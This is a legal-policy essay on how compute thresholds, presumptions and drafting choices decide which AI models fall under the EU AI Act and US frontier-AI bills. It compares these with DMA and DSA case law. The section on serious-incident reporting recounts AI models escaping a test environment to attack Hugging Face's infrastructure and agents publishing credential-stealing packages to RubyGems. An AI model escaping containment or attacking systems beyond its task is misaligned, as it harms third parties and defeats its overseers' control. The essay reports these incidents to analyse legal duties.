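In *Bytedance v Commission* (2024), the General Court of the EU dismissed ByteDance's challenge. The law allows a company to argue that it "exceptionally" falls outside the class, with arguments that "manifestly call into question" the presumptions. From the words "exceptionally" and "manifestly", the court inferred that the company must show "with a high degree of plausibility" that the presumptions are in question. Raising doubts is not enough, but the company need not conclusively disprove a presumption at this stage.

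ByteDance did win some points about evidence. Under a recital, the Commission was to consider only matters directly related to the numerical criteria, but the Court held that the recital's list of such matters was not complete. For one presumption, the only item listed was the number of years above the threshold. That was already the test, so the presumption would have been impossible to rebut if the list were complete. The Court also held that the Commission should not have dismissed low EU turnover as irrelevant, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Take a Big Basket, Everyone Looks Small*. But ByteDance had not proved that obstacles in the EU prevented it from using its global wealth there.

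Companies have rebutted these presumptions. Wolters Kluwer reports that the Commission accepted Samsung's arguments about its browser outright, and decided after a fuller investigation not to designate Apple's iMessage or Microsoft's Bing, Edge and advertising services.

On October 15, 2026, Advocate General Biondi advised the Court of Justice to dismiss ByteDance's appeal, in an opinion limited to some of the company's arguments. *The DMA's first opinion, and the case law it walked past* (Schrepel, 2026) reports that Biondi would require a company to present "genuinely compelling" arguments without easily identifiable weaknesses. Biondi would then require the Commission to open an investigation, even though the law says only that it "may". A judgment was still months away in October. The judges follow such opinions in about four cases out of five, according to *Setback for TikTok as EU court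 adviser backs gatekeeper label* (The Straits Times).

### Zalando and how to count

The Digital Services Act's threshold of 45 million monthly users in the EU is not always simple to apply. The online shop Zalando sells its own goods and also lets outside sellers use its site. Only the second activity makes it an "online platform" under the act. When the Commission designated Zalando as a very large platform in 2023, it counted all 83 million of the site's users. Zalando argued that only people exposed to outside sellers' products should count, and it estimated from those sellers' share of sales that there were about 31 million such users.

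In September 2025 the General Court ruled for the Commission against Zalando. eucrim reports that a person counts toward the user threshold if the platform exposes them to any outside seller's content, even if they buy nothing. Zalando could not identify which users had seen such content, so the Court counted them all, according to RPC's *European Commission dismisses Zalando's VLOP appeal under the Digital Services Act*. The Court also rejected Zalando's arguments about legal certainty and proportionality. Courthouse News reports that the judges accepted some vagueness in a term that must fit many kinds of platform, and considered a simple user threshold reasonable given the risks very large platforms can create.

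Zalando told Euronews (2025) that it would appeal, and complained that there was no common counting method. In November 2025 the General Court also dismissed Amazon's challenge to its designation.

The same approach could matter for compute. Suppose a developer used 1.2 × 10^25 operations in all and claims that 3 × 10^24 of them went into failed experiments, which the Commission's guidelines exclude. The remaining 9 × 10^24 would be below the threshold. If the developer's records don't distinguish the failed experiments from the rest, *Zalando* suggests that a court would count all the operations.

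Companies can still object to the way the Commission adopts a counting method. In *TikTok Technology v Commission* (2025), the EU's General Court annulled a decision charging TikTok a supervisory fee that depends partly on user numbers, because the Commission had set its method in individual decisions instead of a delegated act. The Court kept the fee in place temporarily while the Commission corrected this. An AI provider that exceeds the 10^25 threshold only because it generated private training text could cite the case, since no article of the AI Act contains the rule that generating such text counts. The Commission would answer that its guidelines merely follow Recital 111, which lists synthetic data generation among the activities whose computation counts. A court would probably agree, because the recital is consistent with Article 51, which refers to the computation used for training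 without defining it.

Companies also cannot easily avoid a threshold by splitting up a product. On July 8, 2026, the General Court upheld Apple's designation as a gatekeeper and treated the App Store as one service across different devices because its versions share a purpose (Xinhua's *EU court upholds decision designating Apple as gatekeeper under Digital Markets Act* (2026)). The Commission similarly treats everything a provider develops from one main training run as a single AI model.

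### Can Model B rebut the presumption?

The provider of Model B, the weak model at 20 times the AI Act's threshold, faces a rebuttal procedure that resembles ByteDance's but differs in several ways.

| | Digital Markets Act | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| What the company must show | The service does not meet the legal requirements for a gatekeeper | The model does not present systemic risks |
| Where the reasons must lie | The circumstances in which the service operates | The model's specific characteristics |
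| When the Commission rejects the arguments | They do not "manifestly" question the presumptions | They lack support and the provider has not demonstrated the absence of systemic risk |
| Further investigation | Available for strong arguments | No separate stage |
| Time limit for the first decision | 45 working days | None |

The Commission's guidelines apparently borrow the word "manifestly" from the Digital Markets Act, since Article 52 of the AI Act contains only "exceptionally". If a court read "manifestly" as in *Bytedance*, Model B's provider would need to show only "a high degree of plausibility". But a court might demand more under the AI Act, because strong arguments would remove the model from the class rather than just lead to an investigation, as they do under the Digital Markets Act.

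The evidence about Model B is better than ByteDance's evidence about TikTok because laboratories can test Model B directly, while whether TikTok is an "important gateway" is a matter of judgment. Consistently low scores should therefore be enough under either wording.

In *Bytedance*, the General Court did not let ByteDance introduce rebuttal evidence for the first time in court, and Biondi would require all such evidence with the notification. A platform knows its user numbers by then, but Model B's provider may not yet have a model to test, in which case Biondi's rule would exclude the only good evidence that the model is weak. Proportionality is a strong reason to accept later test results, but the provider should still submit a forecast at the start and send the results before the Commission decides.

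### Can the EU reach Model C?

Model C matches the best models with only 6 × 10^24 operations. *Illumina* does not prevent the Commission from designating it, because the AI Act expressly allows designation below the threshold, a kind of safeguard the Merger Regulation lacked. But the Commission probably can't skip the designation and demand that Model C's provider mitigate systemic risk under Article 55 on the ground that the Act would otherwise be ineffective.

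*Illumina* also strengthens the provider's argument that it need not notify the Commission, because the Court of Justice wants companies to be able to tell easily whether they must notify. The text of Article 52(1) still better supports the literal reading, which would require notification, because turnover defined the Commission's jurisdiction in *Illumina*, while compute is only evidence of capability under the AI Act.

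Following *Towercast*, a general law with no compute threshold can apply to Model C in the meantime. If its provider falsely told consumers that the model refused all dangerous requests, the ban on misleading practices in the consumer directive from the Facebook case could apply. The EU's revised product-liability directive covers software that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. If an attacker used Model C to disable a hospital's systems, injured patients could sue the developer but would have to prove that the model was defective and that the defect caused their injuries.

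These laws do not have the treaty's rank, so *Towercast* supports applying them only by analogy. Their main advantage is that they address different matters from the AI Act and do not impose a competing classification of models. A member state that required every developer above 5 × 10^24 operations to follow the Article 55 duties would be in a much weaker position, because the AI Act is meant to give the EU one set of rules and a national threshold would conflict with the one the EU legislature set.

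### Disputes about the AI Act's duties

Lawyers already apply these methods to the duties of providers inside the class. Although the Code of Practice is voluntary, the October 2026 study of the Code published by the European Commission reads it as a court would read legislation, considering ordinary meaning, then surrounding text and related law, then purpose. The drafters invited this approach by asking in the Code for an interpretation focused on systemic risk. The study concentrates on the measure that allocates responsibility for risk, which it finds most in need of clarification, and compares the Code with practice in other safety-critical industries.

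The duty to report "serious incidents" has caused a sharper dispute. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 AI agents were involved, 700 of them in the attack. OpenAI reported it to the EU's AI Office, but LawAI doubts that the Act's literal wording required this.

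The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Of these, LawAI considers only harm to property plausible here, and notes that "property" seems to mean physical objects. The legislature wrote this definition for AI systems, which are products built from models, and did not adapt it when it added duties for the models themselves.

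LawAI therefore argues for reading the duty according to its purpose, which is to tell regulators about dangers they cannot otherwise see. The Commission's guidelines take this approach by including serious cybersecurity breaches, such as a model copying itself out of a secure environment. This example suggests that the model can be the attacker as well as the target. *Zalando* offers some support because, as Pinsent Masons notes, the General Court accepted that the same term can mean different things in different legislative contexts.

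A provider facing a fine would reply that this is one Act with one express definition, and that under *Illumina* the need for effective control cannot widen a law's scope. A court could avoid adding a fifth kind of result to the definition by treating damage to computer systems as harm to property. But the German version uses *Sachschäden*, an ordinary word for damage to physical things, which makes that reading harder to support. The purposive argument is reasonable given the definition's history, but neither a provider nor the Commission can be confident that a court would accept it.

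The uncertainty may already affect what companies report. In May 2026, OpenAI agents flooded RubyGems, a public software repository, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI did not report the incident to the AI Office.

A court is less likely to let the Act's purpose override the limit on which models it covers. An internal model that OpenAI did not intend to release was mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released publicly during the incident, also took part. LawAI argues that Sol's involvement brought the incident within the Act, and that a useful report then had to cover the internal model too. If only internal models had taken part, the AI Office would have had to argue that the Act covers models not placed on the EU market, and LawAI is unsure that the text supports this.

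## How do drafting choices change the outcome?

Courts in the United States and the EU mostly apply a threshold as the legislature wrote it. The people who draft an AI law therefore settle many disputes before anyone sues, and a few words can determine whether the law covers Model A.

### Seven clauses and three models

Suppose a state passes an act that requires developers to publish and follow a safety plan for every model the act covers. The table shows how seven versions of the act would treat three models. Model A, trained with 8 × 10^25 operations, gives expert help with cyberattacks. Model B used 2 × 10^26 operations but is weak. Model C used only 6 × 10^24 operations but matches the most capable models. The first six clauses are hypothetical, and the last condenses a published proposal. Ordinary negligence law stays in place in every version.

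| Design and sample clause | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold: "This act applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations." | Outside | Inside | Outside |
| Presumption: "This act applies to models with dangerous capabilities. The law presumes them in a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, unless its developer proves otherwise." | Inside, if the state proves the capability | Outside, once the developer proves there is none | Inside, if the state proves a dangerous capability |
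| Threshold plus designation: "This act applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and to any other model that the agency designates as equally dangerous." | Inside from designation | Inside | Inside from designation |
| General duty: "Every developer shall take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm. For models trained with more than 10^26 operations, developers shall also publish and follow a safety plan." | Care | Care and plan | Care |
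| Deemed compliance, added to the general duty: "A developer that meets all applicable requirements for safety plans satisfies the duty of care." | Disputed | Plan | Disputed |
| Priority clause, added to the general duty: "If the duty of care conflicts with the rules on safety plans, those rules prevail." | Care | Care and plan | Care |
| Company test: "This act applies to all models of a developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI." | Depends on spending | Depends on spending | Depends on spending |

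Model A can fall under the presumption clause although it is below 10^26, because the clause applies to models with dangerous capabilities and the operation count only determines who bears the burden of proof. This would change if the clause instead read: "A model trained with more than 10^26 operations is a frontier model unless its developer proves that it is harmless." The clause would then cover only models above the threshold, and Models A and C would be excluded no matter what the state could prove about them. Both versions contain a rebuttable presumption, so a summary could describe them identically.

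*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* (Bullock et al., 2024) reports a similar effect in the drafts of California's SB 1047. The May 2024 draft covered models that met the compute threshold *or* a performance test, which guarded against missing efficient models like C. The final version covered only models that met the compute threshold *and* a cost test, which guarded against covering too many cheap models.

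Under the designation clause, Model B stays covered because the agency can add models but cannot remove them. In *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report*, Weil, Arnold and colleagues (2025) suggest exemption procedures for such cases. Some duties might no longer apply to a model that, after months of use, had not materially contributed to a particular risk. The drafter would have to decide whether the developer, an outside body or the regulator makes that judgment, and whether the exemption expires.

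Designation can also have an unwanted effect on negligence suits. If the agency tests Model A and declines to designate it, the developer will show that decision to the jury when the hospital sues. Adding one sentence to the law would limit this effect: "The absence of a designation is not evidence that a model is safe."

The general duty reaches Models A and C only if the act, unlike SB 53, defines the harm without using the threshold.

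A duty of this kind would also go further than current law. According to *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), no existing law or proposal requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risk. ARI adds that each of the three leading developers has retreated from or worked around its own safety commitments in the past two years. The outside verifiers in the FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House bill, would partly fill this gap. But section 5 of the bill penalizes failures such as not hiring a verifier, not giving it access or not answering its reports, and has no penalty for safeguards that the verifier finds inadequate.

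### When doing nothing counts as compliance

The deemed-compliance clause gives Model A's developer an odd defence. Because the safety-plan requirements do not apply to it, the developer can claim to have met "all applicable requirements" by doing nothing. The state would answer that, on this reading, the duty of care would have no effect below 10^26, although the act imposes it on every developer. A court should prefer the state's reading, but the drafter can avoid the argument by protecting only "a developer that publishes and follows a safety plan". Model A's developer could then gain protection by voluntarily publishing and following a plan.

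That wording would still protect Model D's developer, which meets every listed requirement but knows of a danger not on the list. The workplace-safety cases suggest a narrower version, in which compliance satisfies the duty of care "only for the risks that the plan requirements address, and only if the developer does not know that they are inadequate". Weil and colleagues consider any safe harbour that limits ordinary liability "a risky bet" while the size of the risks is uncertain and nobody has identified robust safeguards.

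The FRONTIER Act bill contains a much stronger compliance clause, though it protects verifiers rather than developers. A licensed verifier can lose its immunity from suit only for willful misconduct. Under section 5(q), a verifier that acted consistently with its legal obligations and the government's guidance has not, as a matter of law, committed willful misconduct. Compliance is therefore a complete defence, even if the verifier's methods turn out to be poor.

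### What a priority clause leaves alone

A clause that gives the detailed rules priority does nothing for Model A's developer, because those rules do not apply to Model A. To free that developer, the legislature would have to write a clause such as "The rules on safety plans are the only safety duties that an AI developer owes under any law." This exclusivity clause would also defeat the hospital's negligence suit. A legislator who wanted only to settle conflicts within the act might not notice that the second clause also removes safety duties under other laws.

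Section 8(l) of the FRONTIER Act bill is a priority clause aimed at future laws. Under it, no other law authorizes federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk unless that law expressly refers to section 8. Suppose Congress passes a cybersecurity act in 2029 that lets an agency shut down "dangerous software" but does not mention section 8. The agency probably could not use that power against a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. But one Congress cannot bind the next, so a court would enforce the later act if it clearly covered frontier models.

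### The costs of each design

| Design | Can a developer predict its duties before training? | Regulator's work | Gain from staying just below 10^26 | Small developers | Likely subject of lawsuits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | Yes | Checking logs | Escapes the act | Exempt while large runs are expensive | Which operations count |
| Presumption | Only who bears the burden of proof | Testing models and judging rebuttals | Moves the burden of proof to the state | May face a capability claim | Test results |
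| Threshold plus designation | Yes above the line, no below it | Finding and testing smaller models | Delays the duties | Exempt unless designated | Grounds for designation |
| General duty | The plan, but not how much care | Mostly investigating harm or complaints | Escapes the plan only | All owe care | What was reasonable |
| Deemed compliance | Better than with the general duty alone | Keeping the requirements current | Depends on the wording | Can adopt a plan for protection, if the wording allows | Whether the developer complied |
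| Priority clause | Slightly better than with the general duty alone | Little extra | Escapes the plan only | All owe care | Whether the provisions conflict |
| Company test | Yes, from budgets | Checking accounts and ownership | None | Exempt | Accounting and corporate control |

A fixed threshold gives developers near it a strong reason to keep their counted compute below it. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that developers could leave substantial parts of their work out of the total if the rules excluded repeated computation and discarded branches. Suppose a company spends 6 × 10^25 operations on a shared base, trains two versions from it with 3 × 10^25 each, and keeps the better one. The total is 1.2 × 10^26, but without the discarded version it is 9 × 10^25, which is below the threshold. Counting both versions closes the loophole, though it may also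 include work that added little to the finished model.

The exemption for small developers may not last. Caputo (2025) explains that compute-based rules kept the burden on large companies, which could best bear it, only because capable models needed enormous pretraining runs. He saw increasing evidence that this was changing. Developers have since carried out very large runs, including the one for Grok 4, so his warning was at least premature. But if dangerous models do become cheap to train, a legislature that relies on a fixed threshold can cover them only by lowering it, which would bring in smaller companies.

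### Rules, standards and rapid change

The legal economist Louis Kaplow compared these costs in general terms. In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), he argues that rules usually cost more to create, because somebody has to work out their content in advance. Standards usually cost more to use, because people must interpret them before acting and a court must apply them afterwards. A rule is therefore a better investment when people will apply it many times:

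applications needed = extra cost of writing the rule ÷ saving per application

Suppose a well-researched threshold costs $6 million more to write than a duty of reasonable care, and saves $200,000 in legal advice and testing each time a developer applies it. The threshold recovers its extra cost after 30 applications. If 20 new models a year come near the threshold, it recovers that cost if it lasts two years, but not if the legislature has to research and rewrite it every year.

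By this reasoning, rapid technical change favours standards. American export controls on supercomputers show how quickly a numerical threshold can become outdated. Bullock and colleagues recount that the controls defined a supercomputer by how many millions of theoretical operations it could perform each second. Ordinary commercial computers soon became that fast, and the Clinton administration had to revise the threshold repeatedly. Eventually the measure itself became obsolete, and for several years the controls were ineffective at best.

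But a standard can also become outdated. Courts decide what "reasonable care" means case by case, and a lawsuit over a model released in 2026 might not end until 2030. By then, developers would learn little from the judgment about how to test the models they were building. Kaplow also points out that people are more likely to follow the law when they can cheaply find out what it requires. A developer about to spend $200 million on a training run needs that information before starting.

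The threshold in these laws also took less work to write than the example assumes, because New York and Illinois copied most of California's definition and did not have to develop their own. The larger problem is misclassifying models such as A and B. Kaplow distinguishes when a law gets its content, before or after people act, from how detailed the law is. "More than 10^26 operations" is a very simple rule. A more complex rule could combine operations, test scores and number of users. It would classify models more accurately, but each added element could also become outdated.

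Rapid change therefore affects the threshold and the duty of care differently in the general-duty design. If the threshold only decides who must publish a plan, an outdated one causes some wasted paperwork and missing documents, but the duty of care still applies to Model A. If the threshold decides whether any duty applies, an outdated one can leave Model A with none. Annual agency guidance could make the duty of care easier to apply without a wait of years for court judgments.

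### Covering companies instead of models

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that a law should cover large AI developers, whatever the properties of each model. Their sample clause covers a company if it spent more than $1 billion on research and development aimed at broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one.

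They argue, in part, that training compute is becoming harder to define. When a run fails and restarts from an earlier point, the law must specify whether the repeated work counts. If models keep learning while customers use them, ordinary use might count as training. A large model might also produce a more efficient design, which the company then uses to train a model below the threshold. The law would then have to specify whether the second model has the same legal status as the first. States could answer these questions differently, and companies could exploit the answers.

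They also object that a law covering only models with dangerous capabilities would give companies a reason not to look for those capabilities, much like the knowledge rule in workplace safety. The public still depends on developers for much of what it knows about the risks.

Some dangers do not come from any single model. A company might fail to protect a secret training method from foreign spies, or an employee might sabotage its safety systems. Hundreds of small models working together might be as dangerous as one large model. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks, where a failure in the company's processes can make a safe product risky overnight. A company-based law also does not need to define a "new" model, because it can require reports at regular intervals and before any decision likely to substantially increase capability or risk.

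The argument is persuasive for security and management, but a spending test may miss all three models in the table. At $1 per 10^18 operations, the rate used earlier for SB 1047, training costs $200 million for Model B, $80 million for Model A and $6 million for Model C. None of these runs alone would bring a developer near $1 billion a year. The rest would have to come from spending on salaries, experiments and other models, and Model C's efficient developer may have spent the least on these.

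Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge this weakness. They say that if dangerous abilities spread to companies behind the leaders, company-based regulation will still be necessary but may not be adequate, and that they have no very good answer for the remaining models. Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025) reports that the working group Governor Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047 also cautioned that thresholds based on a developer's properties may miss key players, and thought training compute might be the most attractive option. The blog's example of such a property is employee headcount, which is a much worse measure of AI activity than research spending.

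A company might also divide its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that corporate, labour and banking law already have tests for companies under common control, and that evasion would be obvious because there are so few leading developers. These tests still need careful drafting. The FRONTIER Act, a bill, combines a developer's spending with that of its "affiliates", but the U.S. House of Representatives text defines these only by control "through an intermediary". Read literally, this leaves out a directly owned subsidiary. SB 53 avoids the problem by covering both direct and indirect control.

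A law could also combine the two approaches by applying to any company that has trained at least one model with more than 10^26 operations and requiring it to manage the risks from everything it does. If one company had trained both Model A and Model B, the law would cover the dangerous model because the company had also trained the harmless one. SB 53 comes close to this design because it identifies companies by whether they have trained a large model, but its main chapter counts only risks from frontier models as catastrophic.

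### Ball's draft and the user threshold

Dean Ball's draft statute, *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, uses two company-based thresholds. A developer must publish a safety framework if it and its affiliates have spent at least $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the past 36 months. This covers more companies than the clause in his paper with Ramakrishnan. For example, a developer that spends $400 million a year must publish a framework because it spends $1.2 billion over three years, even though it never spends $1 billion in one year.

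If Model A's developer has spent enough, the draft deals with Model A better than SB 53 does. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers any foundation model and includes cyberattacks whether or not the model acts unsupervised. The draft also helps Model B's developer, which can exclude the model from its framework by explaining why the model cannot pose a material catastrophic risk. But unlike SB 53, the draft does not expressly require developers to follow their frameworks, so the Federal Trade Commission would have to argue that breaking a published promise was deceptive.

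The other threshold is an average of 25 million monthly users in the United States over the preceding 12 months. A developer that reaches it, and whose products minors might foreseeably use, must publish a specification of how its models should behave, including the measures that reduce minors' exposure to sexual content, unlawful contact and assistance with self-harm. Model D's developer would have to address part of the danger that the state laws omit, but only for minors. The draft sets no standard for how well the measures must work.

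A user threshold suits this kind of danger because a model that manipulates some of its users will usually harm more people as it gains users. It is a poor test for Model A, which could help one competent criminal shut down a hospital even if hardly anyone else used it.

Averaging also delays the duty. If a company with no earlier products launched a chatbot that had 60 million users from its first month, the average would reach 25 million only after five months. The company would then have about 120 days to publish its specification, so the document might appear nine or ten months after launch.

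### Questions to answer in the text

- Does the definition of risk depend on the number? If "catastrophic risk" means risk from a model above 10^26 operations, a duty to manage it will never reach Model A.
- Which operations count? The text should deal with artificial training text, failed runs, discarded versions and work by an earlier developer, and say who is responsible when two companies share the total.
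- Which provision prevails? The drafter should answer separately for conflicts within the act and conflicts with other law. "Section 3 prevails over section 9" settles a conflict, while "section 3 states the only duties" removes every other duty.
- Is the list complete? "Means" suggests that it is, and "includes" suggests that it is not. To cover Model D, the drafter could add "any other serious danger that the developer knows of".
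- Who may move the number, and in which direction? "Increase or decrease" allows both. Weil and colleagues recommend a purpose clause that limits future changes, for example to the most advanced models or those that substantially increase a named risk. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wants Congress to have a federal AI centre develop a changing definition based on capabilities, so that different laws do not drift apart.
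- How quickly can the number change? Bullock and colleagues note that federal rulemaking can take from several months to several years, but that Congress can shorten the comment period or set a deadline.
- How does a harmless or outdated model leave the law? The text should name the decision-maker, the evidence required and the date from which the duties end.
- What does compliance prove? It can settle the question of reasonable care, serve as evidence or have no effect. The drafter should also specify which risks it covers and whether it still protects a developer that knows the requirements are inadequate.
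- What does staying below the number prove? If the legislature means nothing by it, it can write: "This act does not imply that a model outside it is safe, or that its developer owes no duty under other law."
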